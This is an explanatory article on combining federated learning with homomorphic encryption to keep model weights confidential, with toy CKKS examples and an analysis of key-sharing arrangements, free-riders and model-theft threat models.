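# Federated learning with homomorphic encryption as a defence against model theft

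## What do federated learning and homomorphic encryption each do?

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each party, called a client, trains the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes. A central server merges these updates into the next version of the model. The clients may be a few hospitals or banks, or a very large number of phones.

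Homomorphic encryption (HE) is a family of encryption methods that allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Decrypting the result gives what the same arithmetic would have given on the original numbers. Combining HE with federated learning lets a server merge updates that it cannot read.

Combining federated learning with homomorphic encryption could hide the clients' data or the model itself. The updates that clients send carry traces of their training examples, and *FedML-HE* (Jin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks in which a server reconstructs training data from those updates. The model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a readable copy of them can run the model, sell it or leak it. The model owner may therefore want model confidentiality, which means that no unauthorised party can read the weights. The owner is whoever has a proprietary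 claim on the trained model, whether that is the server's operator, the clients jointly or an outside firm. The same encryption can serve either aim, but a design that protects the clients' data may not protect the model at all.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has four steps:

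1. The server picks some of the clients and sends each of them the current global model, which is to say all of its weights.
2. Each client trains that model on its own data, often for several passes.
3. Each client returns its update, either as new weights or as the change in weights.
4. The server averages the updates, and clients with more data count for more.

If client $k$ holds $n_k$ examples, the clients in the round hold $n$ between them, and $w^k_{t+1}$ stands for the weights that client $k$ has after local training, the new global model is

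$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}.$$

Suppose a model has two weights, currently (0.50, −0.20), and is trained by two clients. Client A has 100 examples and client B has 300, so A counts for a quarter of the average and B for three quarters. After local training, A has (0.70, −0.10) and B has (0.30, −0.30). The first weight of the new global model is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.40, and the second is 0.25 × (−0.10) + 0.75 × (−0.30) = −0.25. Averaging the changes instead of the weights gives the same result. A's first weight changed by +0.20 and B's by −0.20, so the weighted average change is −0.10, and 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

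Averaging the weights of two neural networks doesn't generally produce a good network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. The average was bad when the two networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it did much better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging relies on this, so every round begins by sending all the selected clients the same model, which they can read in the ordinary design.

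### Adding numbers that stay encrypted

Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone may have the public key, which turns a readable number (the plaintext) into an unreadable one (the ciphertext). Only the secret key turns it back. With most encryption a ciphertext is good for storing and sending and nothing else, but an HE ciphertext can also go into a calculation. Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection*, write the property as

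$$\mathrm{Enc}(m_1) \otimes \mathrm{Enc}(m_2) = \mathrm{Enc}(m_1 \circ m_2),$$

where $\circ$ is an ordinary operation such as addition or multiplication and $\otimes$ is its counterpart on ciphertexts. (The equals sign is a little loose. Encryption involves fresh randomness, so one number has many possible ciphertexts, and the claim is that both sides decrypt to the same thing.) To "add under encryption" is to carry out the $\otimes$ that matches addition, and "multiply under encryption" has the corresponding meaning. Neither needs the secret key.

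A toy version of CKKS, the HE scheme most used in machine learning, shows how this can work. CKKS takes its name from its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. A ciphertext is a pair $(b, a)$, the secret key is $s$, and the pair encrypts a message $m$ if

$$b + a \cdot s = m + e \pmod q,$$

where $e$ is a small random error that cryptographers call noise. In the real scheme $a$, $b$ and $s$ are polynomials with thousands of coefficients. In the toy they are single whole numbers and $q$ is 10,000, so only the last four digits of any result count, and results above 5,000 stand for negative numbers (9,901 means −99).

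Suppose the secret key is 37 and the two clients above send the server their contributions to the first weight. A contributes a quarter of +0.20, or +0.05, and B contributes three quarters of −0.20, or −0.15. Each client multiplies its contribution by 1,000 to get a whole number, picks a random $a$ and a little noise, and calculates the $b$ that makes the equation hold.

| | Message | Noise | $b$ (sent) | $a$ (sent) |
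|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 50 | 2 | 1,675 | 4,821 |
| Client B | −150 | −1 | 6,419 | 7,390 |
| Server's sum | unknown to the server | unknown to the server | 8,094 | 2,211 |

The server sees only the last two columns, and all it does is add up each one, keeping the last four digits. Someone with the secret key then computes 8,094 + 2,211 × 37 = 89,901, keeps 9,901, reads it as −99 and divides by 1,000. The result is −0.099 instead of the true sum, −0.100, because the two clients' noise was added up along with their messages.

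The security depends on the noise. Without it, anyone who knew or guessed one message could solve the equation for $s$. The toy version is still easy to break, because an attacker can try all 10,000 possible keys. With long polynomials that search is infeasible, and security rests on the difficulty of a problem called Ring Learning With Errors, which is to distinguish random pairs from pairs built with a secret $s$ and a little noise. Clients can encrypt without $s$, because the public key is itself a noisy pair of this kind and they can build valid ciphertexts from it.

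In this example, the clients applied the data weights (a quarter and three quarters) before encrypting. Jin and colleagues have the server do the weighting by default. Multiplying both halves of a ciphertext by a known number multiplies the message inside by the same number, so a server that knows how much data each client has can apply the weights to the ciphertexts. Federated averaging needs only this multiplication and addition.

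### Multiplication and the main schemes

Multiplying one ciphertext by another takes more work, because the product $(b_1 + a_1 s)(b_2 + a_2 s)$ contains a term in $s^2$ and so has three parts instead of two. The holder of the secret key can publish an extra key, the relinearisation key, which the server uses to reduce the product to two parts.

Multiplication also makes the numbers grow. In the toy example, 50 times −150 is −7,500, which is outside the range from −5,000 to 5,000 that four digits can hold. The product has a scale of one million, compared with one thousand for the inputs, so it stands for −0.0075. CKKS therefore starts with a very large $q$, the product of many primes. After each multiplication, the server divides by one of those primes, which restores the scale and leaves a smaller $q$. This step is called rescaling, and a ciphertext's level is the number of rescalings it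 has left. Additions use none, while raising a number to the eighth power by squaring it three times uses three.

How much a scheme can multiply is also the usual way of classifying it. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) distinguishes partially homomorphic schemes, which offer one operation without limit, from somewhat homomorphic schemes, which restrict how often each operation can occur, and fully homomorphic ones, which allow several operations any number of times. Four schemes come up again and again in federated learning:

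- **Paillier** (1999) is partially homomorphic. It adds encrypted numbers and multiplies them by known constants, which is enough for federated averaging, but there is no known way to multiply two Paillier ciphertexts together without the secret key. A quantum computer could also break it, as *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning* (2025) points out. The other three schemes rest on lattice problems, which researchers expect to withstand quantum attack.
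- **BFV** computes exactly on whole numbers. It places the message in the high digits and the noise in the low ones, so that rounding removes the noise for as long as the noise stays under a fixed bound.
- **CKKS** computes approximately on real numbers. It lets the noise stay in the last digits of the answer, as with the −0.099 above, and treats it like any other rounding error. Neural networks tolerate small errors of this sort, and their weights are fractions to begin with.
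- **TFHE** works on single bits or very small numbers, one logical operation at a time. To use it for machine learning, one has to convert the weights to binary first.

CKKS and BFV have the further advantage of packing, which stores a whole vector of numbers in separate slots of one ciphertext. A single addition or multiplication then acts on all the slots at once. *HE-LRM* (2025), which describes an encrypted recommendation system, gives 32,768 slots as typical. The larger of the two digit-recognition networks that McMahan and colleagues used has 1,663,370 weights, so a client could pack its entire update into 51 ciphertexts of that size. The server can also rotate the slots, which it needs to do whenever a calculation combines numbers in different positions of the same vector.

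### Functions that are neither sums nor products

Additions and multiplications can compute any polynomial, but no other function. Neural networks also need functions that are not polynomials. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, contains an exponential and a division. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, contains a comparison. To evaluate such a function on ciphertexts, one has to replace it with a polynomial.

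For the sigmoid a simple candidate is

$$\sigma(x) \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{x}{4} - \frac{x^3}{48}.$$

At $x = 1$ this gives 0.729, close to the true value of 0.731, but at $x = 4$ it gives 0.167 when the true value is 0.982. So the polynomial is usable only on a limited range of inputs, and the system's designer has to know that range in advance, even though the inputs will be encrypted when they arrive.

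Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, had to solve this for a language model with eight billion weights. They measured the inputs to each troublesome function on sample text, added a safety margin, and fitted the polynomial with the smallest worst-case error over the resulting interval. The degree of the polynomial rises with the width of the interval and with the accuracy required, and a higher degree means more multiplications and more levels. A few unusually large values inside the network can therefore make the calculation dearer for every number in the ciphertext. (Their system encrypts the user's prompt, while the server holds the weights in readable form. It protects data and does nothing to hide the model.)

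None of this affects a server that only averages updates. It matters when someone wants to run or train a network under encryption, because each layer uses up levels until none are left. The alternative to decrypting at that point is bootstrapping, which turns the exhausted ciphertext into a fresh one containing the same message. The server receives an encrypted copy of the secret key and uses it to compute the decryption formula, $b + a \cdot s$, under encryption. The result has levels available for further computation and stays encrypted throughout, so the server never sees the message.

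The difficult step is keeping only the last four digits or, in general, reducing modulo $q$. This is neither a sum nor a product, so conventional CKKS bootstrapping approximates it with a high-degree polynomial, which uses up many of the levels that bootstrapping is supposed to restore. Newer methods wrap the numbers around a circle of circumference $q$, where going round any whole number of times makes no difference, so the reduction happens automatically. *TUTTI* (Köstler and Guimarães, 2026) reports the state of the art. Conventional bootstrapping of 32,768 numbers takes about nine seconds on one processor core and 1.09 seconds on 32 cores. The paper's own method refreshes 4,096 numbers in 46 to 83 milliseconds on 192 threads, depending on whether it restores one level or as many as nine.

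TFHE used to be the clear choice for refreshing a single value quickly, but CKKS can now be faster. On 32 threads, Köstler and Guimarães's CKKS method takes 4.6 milliseconds for one number, against 7.3 for a leading TFHE implementation. The two aren't fully comparable, because TFHE refreshes an exact four-bit value and can apply an arbitrary lookup table in the same step, while the CKKS method returns an approximate number with about six and a half bits of precision.

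### Splitting the secret key

In multiparty HE, no single party holds the secret key. *Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption from Ring-Learning-with-Errors* (Mouchet, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues, 2021) defines it as HE in which the secret key is a function of keys that the parties hold separately. Nobody ever assembles the full key, so the parties must work together to decrypt or to do anything else that would normally require it.

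The toy scheme's secret key, 37, is easy to split between two clients, with A holding 15 and B holding 22. To decrypt the server's sum (8,094, 2,211), A computes 2,211 × 15 and keeps the last four digits, 3,165. B does the same with 22 and gets 8,642. Adding both results to 8,094 and keeping the last four digits gives 9,901, which represents −99, as before.

Because the number 2,211 is public, anyone who sees A's partial result of 3,165 can work backwards to 15. Each party therefore adds extra noise, known as smudging noise, to its partial result before publishing it. This is difficult to get right. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) argues that the commonly used security definition misses some weaknesses that arise when federated learning relies on split keys. That definition covers an attacker who sees ciphertexts, but federated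 learning also reveals decrypted results each round.

The parties can share the key so that any seven out of ten can decrypt, which is called a decryption threshold of seven. Six colluding parties then learn nothing from the ciphertexts, and the others can still decrypt if three are offline. Raising the threshold to ten gives the strongest protection, but a single client with a broken connection can then prevent decryption. Mouchet and colleagues also describe a multi-key variant, in which each party encrypts under its own key and only the parties whose inputs were used in a calculation have to help decrypt the result.

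### Curious, malicious and colluding parties

Any claim that such a system is secure depends on an assumption about how the parties behave. A semi-honest party, also called honest-but-curious, follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from everything it sees. A malicious party may depart from the protocol. Fan and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues, assume only semi-honest attackers.

HE hides numbers but doesn't protect them from tampering. A malicious server in the toy example could add 500 to its $b$, and the decrypted sum would be 0.401 instead of −0.099. The server could do this without learning what either client sent, and the change would not be detectable from the ciphertext.

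Semi-honest parties, like malicious ones, can collude by pooling what they know. In the system that Jin and colleagues built, all clients share one secret key by default. The server has everyone's ciphertexts but no key, and each client has the key but not the other clients' ciphertexts, so a client and the server together can decrypt every update. Splitting the key prevents this, and *Operator-Theoretic Framework for Gradient-Free Federated Learning* (2025) describes multi-key schemes as secure even when all participants but one collude.

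That guarantee covers the ciphertexts but not what the decrypted result reveals. Client A can subtract its own contribution of +0.05 from the sum of about −0.10 to find that B contributed about −0.15. In a larger group, all the clients but one can combine their updates and do the same subtraction to find the last client's update, no matter how the group has split its key.

A client can steal the model without colluding with anyone, by carrying out every step correctly and then keeping the readable model the server sent it at the start of the round. Such a client counts as semi-honest rather than malicious in this technical sense.

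## Why can a participant take the model?

Federated learning sends the model to clients so that their data can stay in place. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey, describes the aim as data minimisation, meaning that raw data never leaves the client and the server gets only updates, which it needs to hold only briefly. This principle limits what clients send but not what they receive, and each client needs the model in order to train it.

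A client that wants to steal the model therefore has no defence to break. Liang and Wang (2023) point out in *FedCIP* that the client can also steal it repeatedly. Training produces a new global model every round, so a client that otherwise behaves honestly can keep taking better versions for as long as the project runs.

### The possible thieves

What a thief can read depends on its role in the system. *FedRight* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a malicious client, who takes part in training, from a later recipient, who obtains the finished model. The later recipient generally has only the weights. The client also knows the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), the learning rate and the rule for combining updates, so it could continue the training by itself. The other possible thieves are the server and anyone who breaks into a machine.

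| Possible thief | What it can read in the ordinary design |
|---|---|
| Client | The global model in every round it takes part in, and the training settings |
| Server | The global model and each client's separate update, in every round |
| Intruder | Whatever the client or server it has broken into can read |
| Later recipient | The finished weights, or only the model's answers if the owner runs it as a service |

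Every client that joins adds another place where an outsider can steal the same weights. Ten hospitals and a server make eleven such places. With phones there can be far more, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes that a finished model may be on hundreds of millions of devices. An attacker with full control of one device can read the weights on it. Partial control may allow only queries, but a patient attacker can sometimes imitate a model using only its answers (model extraction).

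The server's operator is a potential thief only if someone else owns the model, since an owner's copy is legitimate. Chen and colleagues trust the server and suspect the clients, while work on encrypting updates usually trusts the clients and suspects the server. A system that is secure under one of these assumptions may offer no protection under the other.

### Joining in order to get the model

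Some clients may join only to get the model. Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, introduced the idea of a free-rider, a client without data that makes up its updates to receive the global model or some other reward. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also counts selfish free-riders, which have data and computing power but withhold them. *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* (2022) gives the example of a loan-evaluation system for banks, in which one participant uploads fake updates and receives a good model built on the others' data.

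The simplest fake is to send back the weights that the server has just sent out. Recall clients A and B, whose average moved the first weight of their model from 0.50 to 0.40. Suppose that client C joins them, claims to have 100 examples, has none, and returns 0.50. The new average is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.70 + 300 \times 0.30 + 100 \times 0.50}{500} = 0.42.$$

The weight has moved by 0.08 instead of 0.10. In general, if free-riders claim a share $p$ of all the examples, and the honest clients' average for the round is $\bar w_{t+1}$, the new global model is

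$$w_{t+1} = (1-p)\,\bar w_{t+1} + p\,w_t,$$

so each round covers only a fraction $1-p$ of the distance that the honest clients would have covered alone. This slows training down but does not pull it towards a different result.

Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020) proved in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* that, under simplifying assumptions, training with free-riders converges on average to the model that the honest clients would have reached without them. A server can easily notice a client that returns exactly what it received, so they also studied free-riders that add random noise. The noise is sized to match the change between the first two global models and shrinks in later rounds, and the convergence result still holds.

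A further test of the attack used five honest clients and growing numbers of free-riders. When the free-riders claimed to hold half of all the data, training was slightly slower and the final model was about as accurate as before. When they claimed 90%, with 45 free-riders to five honest clients, training could not converge in a reasonable number of rounds. Accuracy still stayed within the range that honest training produced, because the model did most of its learning early on. So free-riders can outnumber honest clients and still get a useful model.

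It may be hard to say in practice where free-riding begins. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on federated learning between organisations. Clients with the least or worst data often gain the most from a shared model. This worried the interviewees, and it is why projects tend to form between organisations of similar size. A small hospital that contributes its 200 genuine records isn't technically a free-rider, but its larger partners may see little difference between it and one.

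Servers can try to detect free-riders. Nakamura (2026), in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, addresses a difficult case, in which clients train honestly for the first two rounds and then stop. Each client must report, for every weight in the network's second-to-last layer, how many of its local training steps moved that weight by more than the average amount. The server works out what this report would look like if a client had faked its update from earlier global models, and flags clients whose reports resemble the fake. It also flags clients whose reports differ too much from everyone else's. The method reached an F1 score of at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings, where F1 combines the share of free-riders caught with the share of flagged clients who are free-riders, and 1 is perfect. When there were no free-riders, it wrongly flagged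 about 9% of clients on one dataset and 10% on another.

Such a detector does little against theft, even when it works. Nakamura's server leaves a flagged client's update out of the average but keeps sending that client the global model. A server could stop sending the model, but the client would still have the versions it had already received. The method also requires the server to see the updates, which encryption would prevent. A client that trains honestly and keeps a copy of the model passes the test, because its updates have nothing wrong with them.

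### Spoiling the shared model and keeping a better one

A free-rider wants the shared model to be good. A competitor may prefer that everyone else's copy be bad. Zhang and Ye (2025), in *FedThief*, designed an attack for a coalition of clients with this motive. In each round, every attacker does the following:

1. It trains a "malicious model", which tracks the global model, on its own data. It distorts the resulting update and sends the distorted version to the server.
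2. It applies the server's new global update to the malicious model, which thus picks up what the honest clients have learned, along with the damage.
3. It trains a private model on its own data. The attackers average their private updates among themselves and never send them to the server.
4. It applies its distorted update, and nothing else, to an "error model", which shows what the sabotage does by itself.
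5. Using a fifth of its data that it has set aside, it fits a small classifier that combines the outputs of these three models into one prediction.

The combination is the model that the attacker actually uses, and the private model also trains to imitate it.

Zhang and Ye simulated 50 clients with equal shares of three image datasets. They tried three kinds of distortion and six ways of combining updates, several of which are supposed to resist sabotage. The attack gave its largest lead on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. These are the accuracies under a distortion that consists of small, consistent shifts:

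| Combining rule | Attackers | Shared model, no attack | Shared model, attacked | Attackers' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 20% | 61.28% | 50.79% | 53.05% |
| Federated averaging | 40% | 61.28% | 41.43% | 52.24% |
| Bulyan (filters outliers) | 40% | 59.42% | 16.23% | 51.61% |

The 35-point lead in the last row is exceptional. With 20% attackers, the lead was never more than about four points on any dataset, and in nine of the 108 settings the attackers ended up slightly behind the shared model. On CIFAR-10, the attackers' model was also worse in every setting than the model everyone would have had without the attack. So the attack makes sense only for someone who cares more about being ahead of the other participants than about having a good model.

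The attackers owed most of their accuracy to their own pooled data, which no encryption of the global model could take away. In a test with another kind of distortion, a coalition of 20% of the clients reached 49.27% on CIFAR-10 with the private model alone and 57.55% with the full combination. For a coalition of 40%, the figures were 50.18% and 55.99%. Access to the shared model therefore added roughly six to eight points. The equal split of the data probably helped the attackers too, since Zhang and Ye expect the gains to shrink when their data is sparse or unrepresentative.

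### What a thief can do with the weights

The most obvious reason to steal a model is commercial. Fraboni and colleagues note that a model trained on exclusive data can be very valuable, and that its owners may prefer to sell access online, with a limit on queries, rather than distribute the model itself. A thief with the weights can ignore the limit, offer a rival service or sell copies.

The thief will probably alter the stolen model in case the owner has hidden an identifying mark (a watermark) in it. Liang and Wang describe two methods. In fine-tuning, the thief trains the model for more rounds on its own data, which shifts all the weights a little. In pruning, the thief removes the weights that matter least. Chen and colleagues assume that a competent thief can do this with almost no loss of accuracy. A client is well placed to fine-tune because it has suitable data and has already been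 doing the same kind of training.

Readable weights also reveal things about the training data. *FuSeFL* (Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini, 2025) names two attacks on a model that clients can read: model inversion, which tries to reconstruct private inputs, and membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. Membership inference works because a network usually makes smaller errors on examples it has trained on. Someone with the weights can run a patient's record through the model and take an unusually small error as a sign that it was in the training set. If all the training records came from patients with one disease, knowing that a patient's record was among them reveals the diagnosis.

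If client A can read the global model, it can also work out client B's update by subtraction. A could then try to reconstruct B's training data from that update, as a curious server might.

### Data privacy and model confidentiality

A readable model leaks data, but a defence against that leak may do nothing to stop a client from taking the model. Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise so that the finished model hardly depends on any one client's data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes it as the state of the art for limiting what a released model discloses about individuals, but a client can copy a differentially private model as easily as any other.

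A firm could also keep its model confidential without keeping the data private, by having clients upload their raw data to its server. Hiding the weights from clients during federated training helps protect both, because it blocks membership inference and subtraction by anyone who would need the weights to carry them out. But the server may still read the individual updates unless the design prevents that too.

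### Whose property is at stake

The clearest case is a firm that has developed a model at its own expense and wants to improve it on data held by hospitals or banks. Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini have this situation in mind when they call model privacy an underappreciated concern. No client is authorised to read the model, but the first message of the first round already contains the firm's weights, before any client has contributed anything. The firm therefore needs a design in which clients train the model without ever holding a readable copy.

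In a consortium of equals, the clients own the model jointly. According to Kuo and colleagues, current projects generally ask all members for roughly equal contributions and then give them all the final model. Hiding the intermediate versions from members would then do little to prevent theft, because each member will receive a better version at the end. The consortium has more reason to worry about outsiders, free-riders and members who use the model in ways the others haven't agreed to. *Poseidon* (Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues, 2020) considers a stricter arrangement, in which tens of hospitals trust only themselves. The model stays encrypted even after training, and the hospitals obtain predictions from it without anyone reading the weights.

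The third case is a group of clients that fine-tunes a public model, for example several law firms adapting a language model that anyone can download. The final weights are the public weights plus a change, and only the change is secret. A thief who gets the final weights can recover the change by subtracting the public ones. A participant who steals the model gains only its advantage over a version fine-tuned on that participant's own data, and this advantage may be small if the participant has plenty of data. Many fine-tuning methods leave the original weights alone and train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. With these methods, the group needs to protect only the adapter.

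### Evidence of actual theft

None of these works documents a real theft from a federated project. Fraboni and colleagues, Zhang and Ye, and Nakamura ran simulations on standard datasets, while Liang and Wang, and Chen and colleagues, assume a hypothetical thief and design a countermeasure. The works establish that a participant can take the model and that some would have a motive, but not how often it happens.

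The closest evidence from practice comes from interviews by Kuo and colleagues. Intellectual property was a major concern in industries where data gives a company its competitive advantage, but the study reports no case of a client stealing a model. This is only weakly reassuring, because the interviews were about obstacles to adopting federated learning rather than security incidents. A client that copies the model file also leaves no sign of it in the training process, so a victim might never find out.

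The projects were also unusually safe. All the interviewees said their projects were between organisations with established relationships, under contracts that covered access to the model, its permitted uses and penalties for violations. A federation open to strangers would attract a different sort of participant. Kuo and colleagues observe that the contracts add no technical defence but let the injured party take legal action once it has discovered the theft and shown who was responsible.

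## Does encrypting the updates stop participants from taking the model?

In the usual design, encrypting the updates doesn't stop participants from taking the model, because every client still gets a readable copy in every round, as in ordinary federated learning. The clients encrypt their updates, the server adds them up without being able to read them, and the clients decrypt the total for the next round of training. This method, called encrypted aggregation, hides the model from the server and from eavesdroppers on the network.

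### One round, step by step

Jin and colleagues described the procedure for their system FedML-HE in 2023, and later designs have mostly kept its outline. Before training starts, a key authority generates a key pair and gives the secret key to all the clients but not to the server. Suppose clients A and B from the earlier example use this system and encrypt all their weights. The first weight of the global model is 0.50 when the round begins.

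| Step | What the server can read | What client A can read |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The server sends out the encrypted global model | Nothing | Nothing yet |
| 2. Each client decrypts it with the secret key | Nothing | The global model, including the weight 0.50 |
| 3. Each client trains the model on its own data | Nothing | Its own new weight, 0.70 |
| 4. Each client encrypts its new weights and sends them | How much data each client has | Nothing new |
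| 5. The server multiplies each ciphertext by the client's share of the data and adds the results | Nothing | Nothing new |
| 6. The next round begins, and each client decrypts the result | Nothing | The new global model, including the weight 0.40 |

Client B sees the same global model as client A, and its own new weight of 0.30. An eavesdropper who records all the traffic sees only ciphertexts.

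The clients can't skip step 2. To compute an update, a client has to run its data through the model and measure how the error changes with each weight, and ordinary training software needs readable weights to do this. Training on weights that stay encrypted is possible, but it takes much more computation and differs from encrypted aggregation.

The security proof for FedML-HE allows clients to see the global model. Proofs of this kind show that an attacker learns no more from the real system than from an imaginary one in which a trusted party does the averaging. In the version that Jin and colleagues use, the trusted party sends the average to all the clients. A client that keeps a copy of the global model has therefore learned only what the proof allows, so the proof doesn't rule out this kind of theft.

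Confidentiality claims about such systems are easy to misread because they may not cover the participants. Correia, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning*, list the confidentiality of the combined weights among their system's guarantees, but they mean confidentiality from the server and outsiders. All their clients have the secret key and decrypt the weights every round.

Even the server learns something about the model. In the system that Correia and colleagues built, the server creates the initial model and sends it out unencrypted, and after each round the clients report how accurate the new model is on their test data. Knowing the initial weights hardly matters if they were random, but if they came from a valuable existing model, the server has had that model from the start.

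### Four ways to hold the key

Encrypted aggregation can work with several arrangements of the secret key, which differ mainly in how well they protect one client's update from the other parties.

| Who holds the secret key | Who can read a single client's update | Who can read the global model | Collusion that exposes single updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clients share one key | Any client that gets hold of the ciphertext | All clients | The server and any one client |
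| Each client holds part of a split key | Only the client that made it | All clients, and the server if it combines the partial decryptions | The server and enough clients to reach the decryption threshold, or all the other clients together |
| The model owner | The owner, unless someone else adds up the updates first | The owner, and the clients if they train on readable weights | The owner and whoever adds up the updates |
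| A third party | The third party, if it receives single ciphertexts | The third party and whoever it sends the result to, usually the clients | The third party and the server |

The last column concerns the clients' data. A client that can read the model can steal it without colluding with anyone. It could also sell its copy to the server's operator, from whom the encryption was supposed to hide the model.

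### One key for all clients

By default, FedML-HE's clients all share one key that can decrypt any client's ciphertexts, so their privacy from one another depends on the server not sharing those ciphertexts and on the network being secure. Jin and colleagues therefore prove the default system secure against an attacker who controls either the server or some of the clients, but not both. They also assume that the key authority doesn't collude with the server.

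A shared key is also hard to revoke. If the server catches a free-rider and stops sending it the model, the free-rider still has the secret key and can decrypt any later version that it intercepts or that a friendly participant passes on. The remaining clients need a new key to shut it out fully.

The consequences are clearest in hybrid HE, a recent variation that makes uploads smaller. Homomorphic ciphertexts are large, which is a problem for phones and sensors. Instead, the client encrypts its update with an ordinary symmetric cipher, which uses one short key for both encryption and decryption and produces ciphertexts about the same size as the original message. The client also sends the symmetric key, encrypted homomorphically. The server then runs the cipher's decryption under homomorphic encryption, which produces a homomorphic ciphertext of the update that the server can add to the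 others.

For example, suppose client A wants to send the number 50, and the cipher turns A's symmetric key into the random-looking number 6,200. A adds the two and sends 6,250. The server uses the encrypted symmetric key to compute a homomorphic encryption of 6,200, then subtracts it from 6,250. This gives the server a homomorphic encryption of 50 without revealing 50 or 6,200. The method leaves the client with little computation but greatly increases the server's.

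Correia and colleagues built the first complete system of this kind for federated learning, using the PASTA cipher and the BFV homomorphic encryption scheme. They tested it on handwritten digits with 12 clients, four of which trained in each round. After ten rounds the model was 97.6% accurate, compared with 98.9% without encryption.

Their version of PASTA and BFV works with whole numbers modulo 65,537, which limits how large the server's sums can be. The clients round each weight to one of 256 values, and the server multiplies each rounded weight by the client's number of training batches. With four clients and 63 batches each, the total can span 256 × 63 × 4 = 64,512 values, just under the limit. BFV also can't divide, so the server sends back a weighted sum and the clients do the division.

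In this system, a trusted authority gives each client its own symmetric key but gives all of them the same homomorphic secret key. Correia and colleagues concede that one malicious client could therefore break the confidentiality of the others' updates. The attack has three steps:

1. Client B intercepts what client A sends to the server, namely A's update under the symmetric cipher and A's symmetric key under BFV.
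2. B decrypts A's symmetric key, using the BFV secret key that all clients have.
3. B uses the symmetric key to decrypt A's update, from which it can try to reconstruct A's data.

The system is secure only if all the clients are honest, and that is what its designers assume.

In 2026, a group that includes several of the same researchers published two repairs in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption*. Both protect the symmetric key on its way to the server. In the first, called masking, the authority gives each client a random number, the mask, and gives the server a copy. The client adds the mask to its symmetric key before encrypting it, and the server subtracts the mask under encryption. If B intercepts and decrypts the message, it gets A's key plus an unknown random number, which is useless. The second method wraps the encrypted key in a layer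 of RSA encryption that only the server can remove. RSA can encrypt only short messages, and the encrypted key takes up about 1.8 megabytes, so with 3,072-bit RSA the client has to split it into 5,743 pieces.

Both methods stop the eavesdropping client without any real loss of accuracy, though an ordinary secure connection between each client and the server, like those that web browsers use, would stop it too. But all the clients still share one BFV key, and the server holds each client's symmetric key encrypted only under BFV. The server and any one client can therefore work together to read everyone's updates. The design assumes that they won't, and it relies on an authority that has generated every key.

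The repair also doesn't change the clients' access to the model, since they still decrypt the global model in every round. *A Privacy-Centric Approach (2025)*, another hybrid design in which a trusted dealer hands out the keys, explicitly requires that each client be able to see its own model and the final combined model, but nothing belonging to other clients.

### A key split among the clients

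If the key is split, the server gains nothing by bribing a single client. Ma, Naas and colleagues (2021) developed an influential version of this idea in *Privacy-preserving Federated Learning based on Multi-key Homomorphic Encryption*. They started from a multi-key form of CKKS, in which each client encrypts under its own key, and found it unsafe for federated learning.

To see why in the toy scheme, suppose A has the key 15, B has the key 22, and each encrypts its contribution to the first weight under its own key. The messages, noise and values of $a$ are the same as before.

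| | Message plus noise | $b$ (sent) | $a$ (sent) | Partial decryption ($a$ × own key) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 52 | 7,737 | 4,821 | 2,315 |
| Client B | −151 | 7,269 | 7,390 | 2,580 |

The server adds the two values of $b$ and gets 5,006. It can't usefully add the values of $a$, because they go with different keys, so it requests a partial decryption from each client of its own $a$. The total is 5,006 + 2,315 + 2,580 = 9,901, which stands for −99, the correct sum. But the server still has A's original $b$, 7,737, and can add A's partial decryption to that alone. This gives 7,737 + 2,315 = 10,052, whose last four digits give A's contribution, 52. A could add more noise to its partial decryption, but enough noise to hide its number would also spoil the total.

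Ma and colleagues solved this by having the clients add their public keys together and encrypt under the sum. All the ciphertexts then correspond to one combined secret key (37 in the toy scheme). Each client computes its partial decryption from the server's total instead of from its own ciphertext, so the partial decryptions can decrypt only the total. In the earlier split-key example, A computed its partial result, 3,165, from the total of 2,211. Adding that result to A's own $b$, 1,675, gives 4,840, which is a meaningless number.

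In *Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Application to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) fixed the same leak without a combined public key. In their scheme, each client hides its ciphertext behind an encrypted random mask, and the masks cancel out only when all the partial decryptions are combined. Clients can therefore generate their keys independently, and new clients can join during a calculation, whereas a combined key normally fixes the membership at the start.

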